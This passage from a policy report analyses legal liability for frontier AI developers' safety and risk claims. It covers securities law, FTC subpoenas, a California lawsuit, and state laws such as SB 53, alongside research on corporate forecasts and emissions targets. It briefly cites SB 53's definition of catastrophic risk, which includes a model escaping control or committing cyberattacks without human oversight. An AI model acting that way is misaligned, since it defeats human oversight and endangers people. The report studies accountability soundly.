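Anthropic's employees made stark risk claims of their own shortly before the prospectus came out. After Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that the risk from current models was low, but most headlines left this out, according to State of AI.

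An employee's personal opinion isn't the company's, and one dissenter doesn't make a filing false. The Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* that a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its view. But Hubinger's role matters, because if a company told investors it had a reliable plan for aligning superintelligence, and the person in charge of alignment had told colleagues that no plan existed, a court could well find that investors needed to know. Anthropic made such a suit harder to win by acknowledging that people inside the company worry about existential risk.

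Two kinds of state law may expose more of these disagreements. Connecticut now requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues point out that investors could use these summaries to argue that executives knew a public statement was false. In California, frontier developers may not prevent or punish reports to the attorney general about violations of the state's AI law by employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. That group probably includes Hubinger, but it might not have included Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

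These rules raise the chance of detecting a lie, but they could also make companies careful about what staff write down, because an executive can't be shown to have ignored a frank estimate they never received.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act on behalf of customers who relied on a false safety claim. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

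*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC asked for records about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make executives testify about their products and to send demands to other AI organisations.

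The FTC can use the two kinds of document together to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. Anthropic's 5% figure for its guardrails would be fairly easy to test this way, because the company's logs should show how often the guardrails trigger. But a subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the FTC may never accuse either company of deception.

The FTC can act against a false statement that a product is secure, because customers choose products partly for their security. Its powers are less suited to a chief executive's prediction that AI might destroy civilization, which isn't obviously a claim about a product. The penalty for a first offence is often light, because the FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company before it can seek fines, which exceed $50,000 for each violation of the order. In 2021, the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's quickest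 way of recovering customers' money.

### The California complaint

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. The groups want a court to block further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

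The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by agreeing with the developers' warnings: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It then quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. The plaintiffs use these warnings as evidence that the companies knew about the danger and carried on.

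The case is therefore mainly about the companies' conduct, but it also shows that a company's warnings in a prospectus can be used against it. The complaint cites the amended Anthropic filing, then two days old, for its statement that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that statement partly to protect itself from investors' claims, but it also helped people who want to close down the company's research.

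However, this legal risk doesn't make warnings more believable, because the complaint is at least as dangerous to a developer that told the truth as to one that exaggerated. It mainly penalises candour. Saying less gives only partial protection, since Meta is also a defendant and the complaint quotes Mark Zuckerberg's much milder remark that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns".

The groups face serious obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. A 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court may help them, because it allows an organisation to meet this test by spending its own resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. Even so, a judge may think that legislators should decide whether to halt frontier AI.

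Public prosecutors don't have to show a loss of their own, and they can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. A developer that widely advertised a false safety claim could therefore face a far larger penalty under this older law than under the new AI laws.

### State laws about catastrophic risk

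California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

The word "misleading" matters because it can cover statements that are literally true. For example, Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, but left out a private estimate that put the multiple just below two. Under SB 53, an attorney general could at least ask whether that statement misled readers about Anthropic's compliance with its framework, and whether the omission was material. A developer that redacts a document required by the law must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version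 for five years, so an investigator could see what readers missed.

SB 53 exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe but has hardly tested it meets the first condition but probably not the second. The federal safe harbour is much more lenient, since even a company that gives no warnings with its forecast is liable only if an executive knew the forecast was false. Under California's rule, an overconfident developer can therefore be liable as well as a dishonest one, but the rule still protects a careful forecast that proves wrong.

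The law covers fewer claims than it first appears to, because it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that safeguards stop criminals from using a model as a hacking tool might fall outside this definition, because the criminals would be overseeing the attack. Most forecasts of when a capability will arrive also fall outside it.

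The greatest weakness is the penalty. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception during drafting. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. An attorney general would need to prove 250 violations for the fines to reach the $250 million minimum stake in the first worked example. The ban applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause doesn't, so they face no fine.

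New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the law's final amendments to March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted its own version in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its fines match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that private citizens can't sue.

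Illinois may do more to catch false statements, because it will require an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving pay that depends on the result. Their audits cover compliance with the section that contains the ban on misleading statements. A $3 million penalty wouldn't be large for a frontier developer even if detection were certain, but an auditor's published finding could help investors bring a much bigger case.

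### Exaggerating the danger

Very few people can sue a developer for making AI sound more dangerous than it is. Someone who decided not to buy shares because of an exaggerated warning cannot sue, because in 1975 the Supreme Court limited securities fraud suits to people who had bought or sold securities. A shareholder who sold too cheaply because of the warning could sue, but would have to prove that the developer knew it was false.

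Investors have a better case when a danger claim also makes a product sound powerful. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is too dangerous to release, although its own tests show it is no better at hacking than the last one. If the share price rises on the announcement and falls when the tests come out, investors who bought in between have lost money because of a false statement. Critics suspected that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview was hype. A deliberately false announcement would be actionable under this theory, but later outside tests supported much of what Anthropic had said.

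A competitor could also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law against false advertising, if a developer's advertisements falsely described the competitor's model as unsafe. The Act doesn't cover most essays and speeches about policy. Courts also broadly protect companies that try to influence lawmakers, even if they want strict rules to hurt a rival. A developer that exaggerates danger to keep newcomers out of the market would do the most damage when lobbying lawmakers, where it is almost immune from liability.

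SB 53 is a partial exception, because it bans false statements that overstate risk as well as those that understate it. In principle, California could fine a large developer for inventing a catastrophic risk from its own model. It couldn't use this ban against a developer that exaggerated the risk from another company's model, because the text refers to the developer's own models. An attorney general is also much more likely to pursue a company that hid a danger than one that exaggerated one.

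There is good reason to penalize understating a risk more than overstating it, since people may die if they don't know about a danger. But unequal penalties distort an honest developer's estimate. Suppose its experts think the annual risk of a disaster is anywhere from 0% to 10%, with every value equally likely. If the penalty per percentage point of error is the same in both directions, the developer minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the midpoint, 5%. If the penalty per point is nine times as large for understatement, it does best to report 9%, because that leaves only a 10% chance that the true figure is higher. If there is no penalty for overstatement, it does best to report 10%. A reader who took that figure as the developer's best estimate would overestimate the risk by a factor of two.

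Real penalties don't work so neatly, and a developer has commercial reasons to sound safe. Its lawyers and sales staff want different things, so the easiest solution is often a warning that doesn't quantify the risk.

### Vague wording, silence and protected forecasts

A company usually faces even less legal risk if it publishes no estimate of its risks. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over silence alone; the omission must have made some statement misleading. The company may still be liable if another rule required it to speak.

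Liability for false statements works best when developers are also required to talk about risk. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one person argued that the ban on false statements is worthwhile only if developers must also discuss catastrophic risk in some detail. Another replied that developers already have reasons to avoid the subject. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but it doesn't require a probability, a test score or a date. A developer can satisfy much of the law with statements that no court would find false.

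A wider safe harbour could make developers more willing to publish numbers. The SEC could widen it without Congress, because the statute already lets it add new kinds of forecast to the definition and make exceptions to the exclusion for initial public offerings. However, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested protecting companies that don't report how highly publicised events affect them, in order to shorten disclosures. An AI developer could then face less liability for leaving out the effects of a well-known safety incident.

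A safe harbour for risk forecasts could instead protect only developers that publish a probability, a date and a resolution criterion. Investors couldn't sue such a developer merely because an event it called 20% likely had happened. They could still sue if its internal estimate had been 60%. Existing law protects many sincere opinions, but a clear rule would spare an honest developer years of litigation to prove its sincerity.

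The developer would then have a reason to avoid making internal estimates, or to ask for a second set that its lawyers preferred. To qualify for protection, it could be required to file its staff's estimates under seal with an outside registry before publishing its forecast. A court could unseal them if investors later had evidence that the forecast didn't match them.

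## What corporate disclosure shows about forecasts, warnings and targets

Frontier developers have little experience of securities law, but other companies have published earnings forecasts and risk warnings under it for decades. Many have also set long-term environmental targets. Researchers have compared these statements with what happened later and tracked how companies changed them when lawsuits became easier or harder to bring. Companies bias their earnings forecasts most where investors would struggle to prove the bias. Companies that miss an emissions target seem to lose almost nothing.

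### Bias in earnings forecasts

Many companies tell investors in advance what they expect to earn. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) compares 955 forecasts that 600 US companies made between 1996 and 2000 with the earnings they later reported. It divides each error by the company's share price, so a company that forecasts $2.00 a share, earns $1.70 and has a share price of $20 has an error of 1.5%.

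Rogers and Stocken examined whether companies with a motive to mislead did so more when investors were less likely to catch them. A company close to bankruptcy wants to look healthy so that investors will keep its managers. A company in an industry with only a few large firms may want to look less profitable to keep newcomers away. Rogers and Stocken assumed that bias is hard to detect when earnings are hard to predict, because an honest manager could have made the same mistake. They judged predictability by five signs, such as how much analysts disagreed and how widely their past errors had varied.

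Both motives seemed to matter. Where earnings were harder to predict, distressed companies made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, and companies in concentrated industries made more pessimistic forecasts than those with many competitors. Neither pattern is likely to be due to chance.

These are still correlations. An unpredictable company near bankruptcy often gets bad surprises, so its managers may have believed their forecasts. Honest error explains the pessimism in concentrated industries less well. But the five signs measure both how hard it is to catch a dishonest forecaster and how hard it is to forecast accurately, so the study can't fully separate lying from error.

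Investors corrected for only some of the bias in companies' earnings forecasts. When a company forecast higher earnings than analysts expected, investors discounted the forecast if it was likely to be too optimistic, apparently by about the right amount. When a company forecast lower earnings, investors took the forecast at face value, even though the bad-news forecasts were also too optimistic, with an average error of 1.8% of the share price, compared with 1.5% for the good-news forecasts. Over the next six weeks or so, share prices fell further at companies whose bad-news forecasts had been predictably too optimistic.

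The public could make the same mistake with danger claims by assuming that a company that admits a danger has admitted all of it. A developer that announces a 5% risk of catastrophe sounds candid even if its own staff put the risk at 15%.

### More forecasts after the 1995 safe harbour

When Congress protected companies from many lawsuits over forecasts in 1995, opponents said it was giving them a "license to lie". In an early review, the SEC's staff thought companies were still reluctant to publish much more than before. But Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, found a significant increase in earnings and sales forecasts among 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies after the law passed. More of the companies published forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose.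 The forecasts did not become significantly less accurate or more biased.

The law protected companies throughout the country at once, so Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected companies for comparison. Technology companies were also booming, which gave them other reasons to publish more forecasts. The study's best evidence that the law caused the increase is that forecasts increased most among the companies at greatest risk of a lawsuit. But those companies may also have had the most volatile share prices, and therefore the most pressure from investors to publish forecasts.

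The steady accuracy is encouraging for advocates of a safe harbour for AI risk forecasts, but Johnson and colleagues studied forecasts that investors could soon check against reported earnings. A developer's forecast about 2035 couldn't be checked for years, so a safe harbour might have a worse effect on its honesty.

### When lawsuits became harder to bring

A 1999 court ruling provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, raised the standard for securities fraud suits. Investors there had to present facts strongly suggesting that a company had been deliberately reckless, while ordinary recklessness was enough in other states.

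Houston, Lin and colleagues used the ruling as a natural experiment in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), they matched 467 companies in the nine states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. Before the ruling, the two groups published about the same number of earnings forecasts. Three years after it, companies in the nine states averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others averaged 3.5. The difference was mostly in forecasts of bad news.

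The companies didn't choose the ruling, so those planning to say less are unlikely to have sorted themselves into the western group. The dot-com crash may complicate the comparison, since it hit California's technology companies hard in the same years. However, the crash can't easily explain why the western companies began to forecast more again after the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007. Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, also studied two changes in the Ninth Circuit and found that both the quantity and quality of disclosure rose and fell with the risk of lawsuits.

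The threat of shareholder lawsuits apparently leads companies to give more warnings but write less clearly. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that western US companies' financial reports became easier to read after a Ninth Circuit ruling made such lawsuits less likely.

These results seem to conflict with those for the 1995 law, after which companies facing less legal risk published more forecasts. This is perhaps because the safe harbour mainly protected companies that made a forecast, while the 1999 ruling also protected companies that kept quiet about bad news. If so, legislators who want AI developers to publish honest risk forecasts should protect the forecasts without protecting developers that hide a known danger.

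Evidence from a third kind of legal change is much weaker. Various states adopted universal demand laws at different times, making it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies published more forecasts after the laws were adopted. But *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of these suits between 1996 and 2015, and no effect on voluntary disclosure.

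The same doubt applies to a more recent study, which examines executives' trades rather than their statements. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that executives and directors traded their own companies' shares more profitably after these laws took effect, and sold more before bad earnings news. If the laws didn't reduce lawsuits, something else may have caused the change, or executives may have felt safer anyway.

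### What companies say after investors sue

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed companies involved in 827 class actions filed over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. After the lawsuits, the companies were less likely to publish an earnings forecast or hold a conference call about their results. The forecasts they did publish covered shorter periods, contained numbers less often and gave wider ranges. Their accuracy hadn't changed, so it seems more likely that the companies were avoiding statements investors could later use against them than that they had become worse at forecasting.

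Lowry (2009) thought the finding was robust but questioned what it showed. Billings (2021), in *Does litigation change managers’ beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, partly answered that question by separating good-news forecasts from bad. The study examined 654 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2015 and compared the sued companies with similar ones that investors hadn't sued. The total number of forecasts fell, as in the earlier work, but the sued companies gave bad news more often and earlier, and good news less often and later. They also became more likely to beat analysts' expectations, perhaps because they had talked those expectations down.

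Investors usually sue after bad news and a steep fall in the share price, so a company that has been sued may simply have more bad news to announce. Comparing it with similar companies reduces this problem, but those companies hadn't been through the same crisis.

Companies seem to have changed their behaviour even though the typical settlement was small. Courts dismissed 53% of the suits in Billings's sample, and the median settlement among the rest was $9.5 million. The lawsuits lasted years and damaged managers' reputations, which may have mattered more to managers than the money.

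If AI developers respond in the same way, a lawsuit over a safety claim would make their next claim more cautious and harder to check. A developer that had said its safeguards stop 98% of attempted cyberattacks might afterwards say only that some attacks may succeed. That statement would be less likely to mislead anyone, but nobody could show it was wrong.

### Risk warnings and boilerplate

Since 2005, the SEC has required companies to list their main risk factors in their annual reports. A company doesn't have to say how likely a risk is or how much it would cost, so critics expected boilerplate that would suit almost any business. Some companies did write this way. For example, the gunmaker Remington Arms warned investors in 2009 about "weather and other Acts of God".

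Campbell, Chen and colleagues nevertheless found useful information in the lists (*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, 2013). In annual reports from 2005 to 2009, they counted words associated with different kinds of risk. Companies that already looked riskier wrote more about their risks and devoted more of the list to the kinds they were most exposed to. When a company wrote more than its circumstances predicted, its share price tended to do worse around the filing date and to be more volatile afterwards.

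This is evidence that warnings track risk, but it doesn't show that the SEC's rule made companies more honest or more careful, because the rule applied to all companies at once. An annual report also contains much other news that could move the share price, though Campbell and colleagues adjusted for much of it. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that most research on these warnings uses data from before the financial crisis.

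Investors seem to learn more from specific warnings than from vague ones. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* used an algorithm to measure how specific each company's warnings were, and found that investors reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific warnings. Companies with more to lose from revealing information to competitors gave less specific warnings. Frontier developers have many trade secrets, so we should expect their warnings to be vague even when they don't intend to mislead.

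Changes in wording can also be informative. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies had lower returns around the filing date when they updated their risk factors. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen's *Lazy Prices* (2020) examined changes to the whole text of annual and quarterly reports. Companies that changed their wording more tended to have worse share returns over the following months. Prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that investors hadn't noticed the changes.

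The company was probably already in trouble when its lawyers updated the report, so the new words probably didn't cause the later losses. That distinction matters little to a reader looking for signs of danger. Someone who has already read Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors could learn more by comparing them with the next version than by rereading the whole list. The November amendment about its research threshold is one such change worth noticing.

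A newly added warning is probably more informative than one a company has repeated for years. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies add cautionary language when their risk of a lawsuit rises but don't remove it when the risk falls. Companies may also list dangers for legal protection, because the required risk factors may count as the warnings they need to qualify for the safe harbour, as Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) note in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*. A long list of dangers may therefore save a company money, so it works poorly as a costly signal.

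### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

In 2017, Finland's national airline, Finnair, said it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, it didn't mention the target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set two new targets instead, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

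*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020, using their reports to CDP, an organisation that collects corporate climate data. Each target had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought. About 61% of the companies met their targets, 9% missed them, and 31% had not disclosed a result by 2021.

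| | Met | Missed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Companies that issued a press release about the result | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies whose result the media covered | 48 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the 320 companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from a company's reported emissions, 63% of the targets that disappeared would have been missed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, or 28% instead of 9%. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of these companies stopped reporting their targets in 2020.

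Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty for missing a target. Share prices didn't react within three days of the news. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed saw no significant worsening in media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no increase in shareholder proposals. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between the two groups, but not for other changes that happened at the same time. The 88 known failures may also be too few to detect a modest penalty.

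After companies announced targets, however, their environmental ratings and media sentiment towards them improved. Their share prices didn't respond significantly, though the sample had only 90 companies. The announcements may not explain all of the improvement, since companies that set targets may have been improving anyway. Still, a company has good reason to make a promise if it gains from making it and loses little by breaking it.

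The few penalties that appeared fell on companies that had admitted failure. Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, 26 acknowledged it in a sustainability report. The media covered three of those 26 and none of the other 62. Shares in two of the three, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expectations over about two weeks around the coverage, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. With only two companies, other news could explain the falls, but if the coverage caused them, a company would have done better not to acknowledge its miss.

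In the report's first worked example, a developer needed a stake of at least $250 million when outsiders detected half of all false claims. If media coverage were the only means of detection, the chance of detection here would be 3 in 88, or 3.4%, and the minimum stake would rise to about $3.7 billion.

### Whether compulsory disclosure helps

Jiang and colleagues found that companies' targets disappeared more often in countries where governments required companies to disclose environmental information. In those countries, 34% of targets disappeared, compared with 22% in countries without such rules. The share of companies that met their targets was also lower, at 57% compared with 71%.

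These figures don't show that the rules backfired, because the countries also differ in their industries, laws and politics. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in countries without the rules may exaggerate their success. A rule that requires a company to report this year's emissions also doesn't necessarily require it to disclose what happened to an old promise. The comparison can't show whether assurance (an outside check of the figures) would improve conduct, because the results came from the companies' own reports.

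More recent figures show a similar gap between reporting emissions and promising to cut them. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026), 82% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclose emissions from their suppliers and customers, but only 33% have an explicit target for reducing them. In a poll, 55% of executives named cost, return on investment or competing uses of capital as a likely reason to adjust or delay a climate target. A frontier AI developer has a similar conflict when a promised safety project needs the same chips as its next model.

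### Which evidence applies to AI developers

Rogers and Stocken describe a model that helps explain why earnings forecasts can be fairly honest even though they are cheap talk. In the model, a manager who makes many forecasts will almost always tell the truth if later earnings reports reveal enough about whether the forecasts were honest, the manager cares enough about the future, and investors judge the record over a long enough period. Public companies often meet these conditions because they report earnings every quarter and outside auditors check the annual figures.

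Few risk claims meet all three conditions, because a developer may think its next model will decide the race, and a forecast of catastrophe may never be clearly confirmed or refuted.

| AI developer's claim | Closest corporate equivalent | When outsiders could learn the result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue next quarter | Earnings forecast | Within months |
| The next model's score on a fixed test | Earnings forecast, without the audit | When the model comes out |
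| How often a model's guardrails trigger | Earnings forecast, without the audit | At any time, with access to the logs |
| Better protection for model weights by 2030 | Climate target | In 2030, if the developer reports it |
| AI that matches Nobel Prize winners by early 2027 | Climate target | In 2027, after an argument about what counts |
| AI could cause human extinction | Risk factor | Perhaps never |

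The evidence on earnings suggests that developers will bias their claims about test scores and guardrails most when an honest mistake would look the same as a lie. Regular measurement by an outsider should therefore reduce the bias. The comparison is imperfect because accountants have standard rules for measuring earnings, whereas a developer can often choose its own test.

Long-term safety goals are more like emissions targets. A developer can benefit as soon as it announces a goal, but the deadline may be years away, and the developer may decide whether to report the result. Anthropic already grades its own progress on many of its safety goals. Climate targets are easier to check in one respect, because emissions data allowed Jiang and colleagues to calculate the results of many vanished targets. If a developer dropped a goal to make its models "well aligned", outsiders would have no comparable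 figure to show whether it had met that goal.

But frontier developers get far more attention than most of the 1,041 companies, so a missed AI forecast is much more likely to be noticed than a missed emissions target. Attention doesn't guarantee a penalty, as Amodei's forecast about code showed.

Outsiders also know less about which way an AI developer's forecasts are likely to be biased. Suppose they expect a capability to arrive in ten years, and a developer that knows the true date says four. If they know the developer always names a date two years too early, they can correct the forecast to six years. If the bias could go in either direction, and they are as unsure about its size as they were about the date, they should move only halfway towards the developer's figure, to seven years. Rogers and Stocken cite theoretical work with the same implication for investors, who can remove a bias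 they understand but have to discount the whole report when they don't know the manager's motives. An honest developer then finds it harder to convince anyone, because the audience discounts its claims too.

Developers could make some of their long-term goals more like earnings forecasts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce the results of their emissions targets on set dates, as they do with earnings. A developer with a five-year goal for protecting its model weights could set a measurable milestone for each year, have an outsider test whether it met the milestone, and publish the result on a date fixed in advance. It could also publicly list every old goal beside its replacement. Outsiders would then get five results instead of one, and they could see when the developer had dropped a goal.
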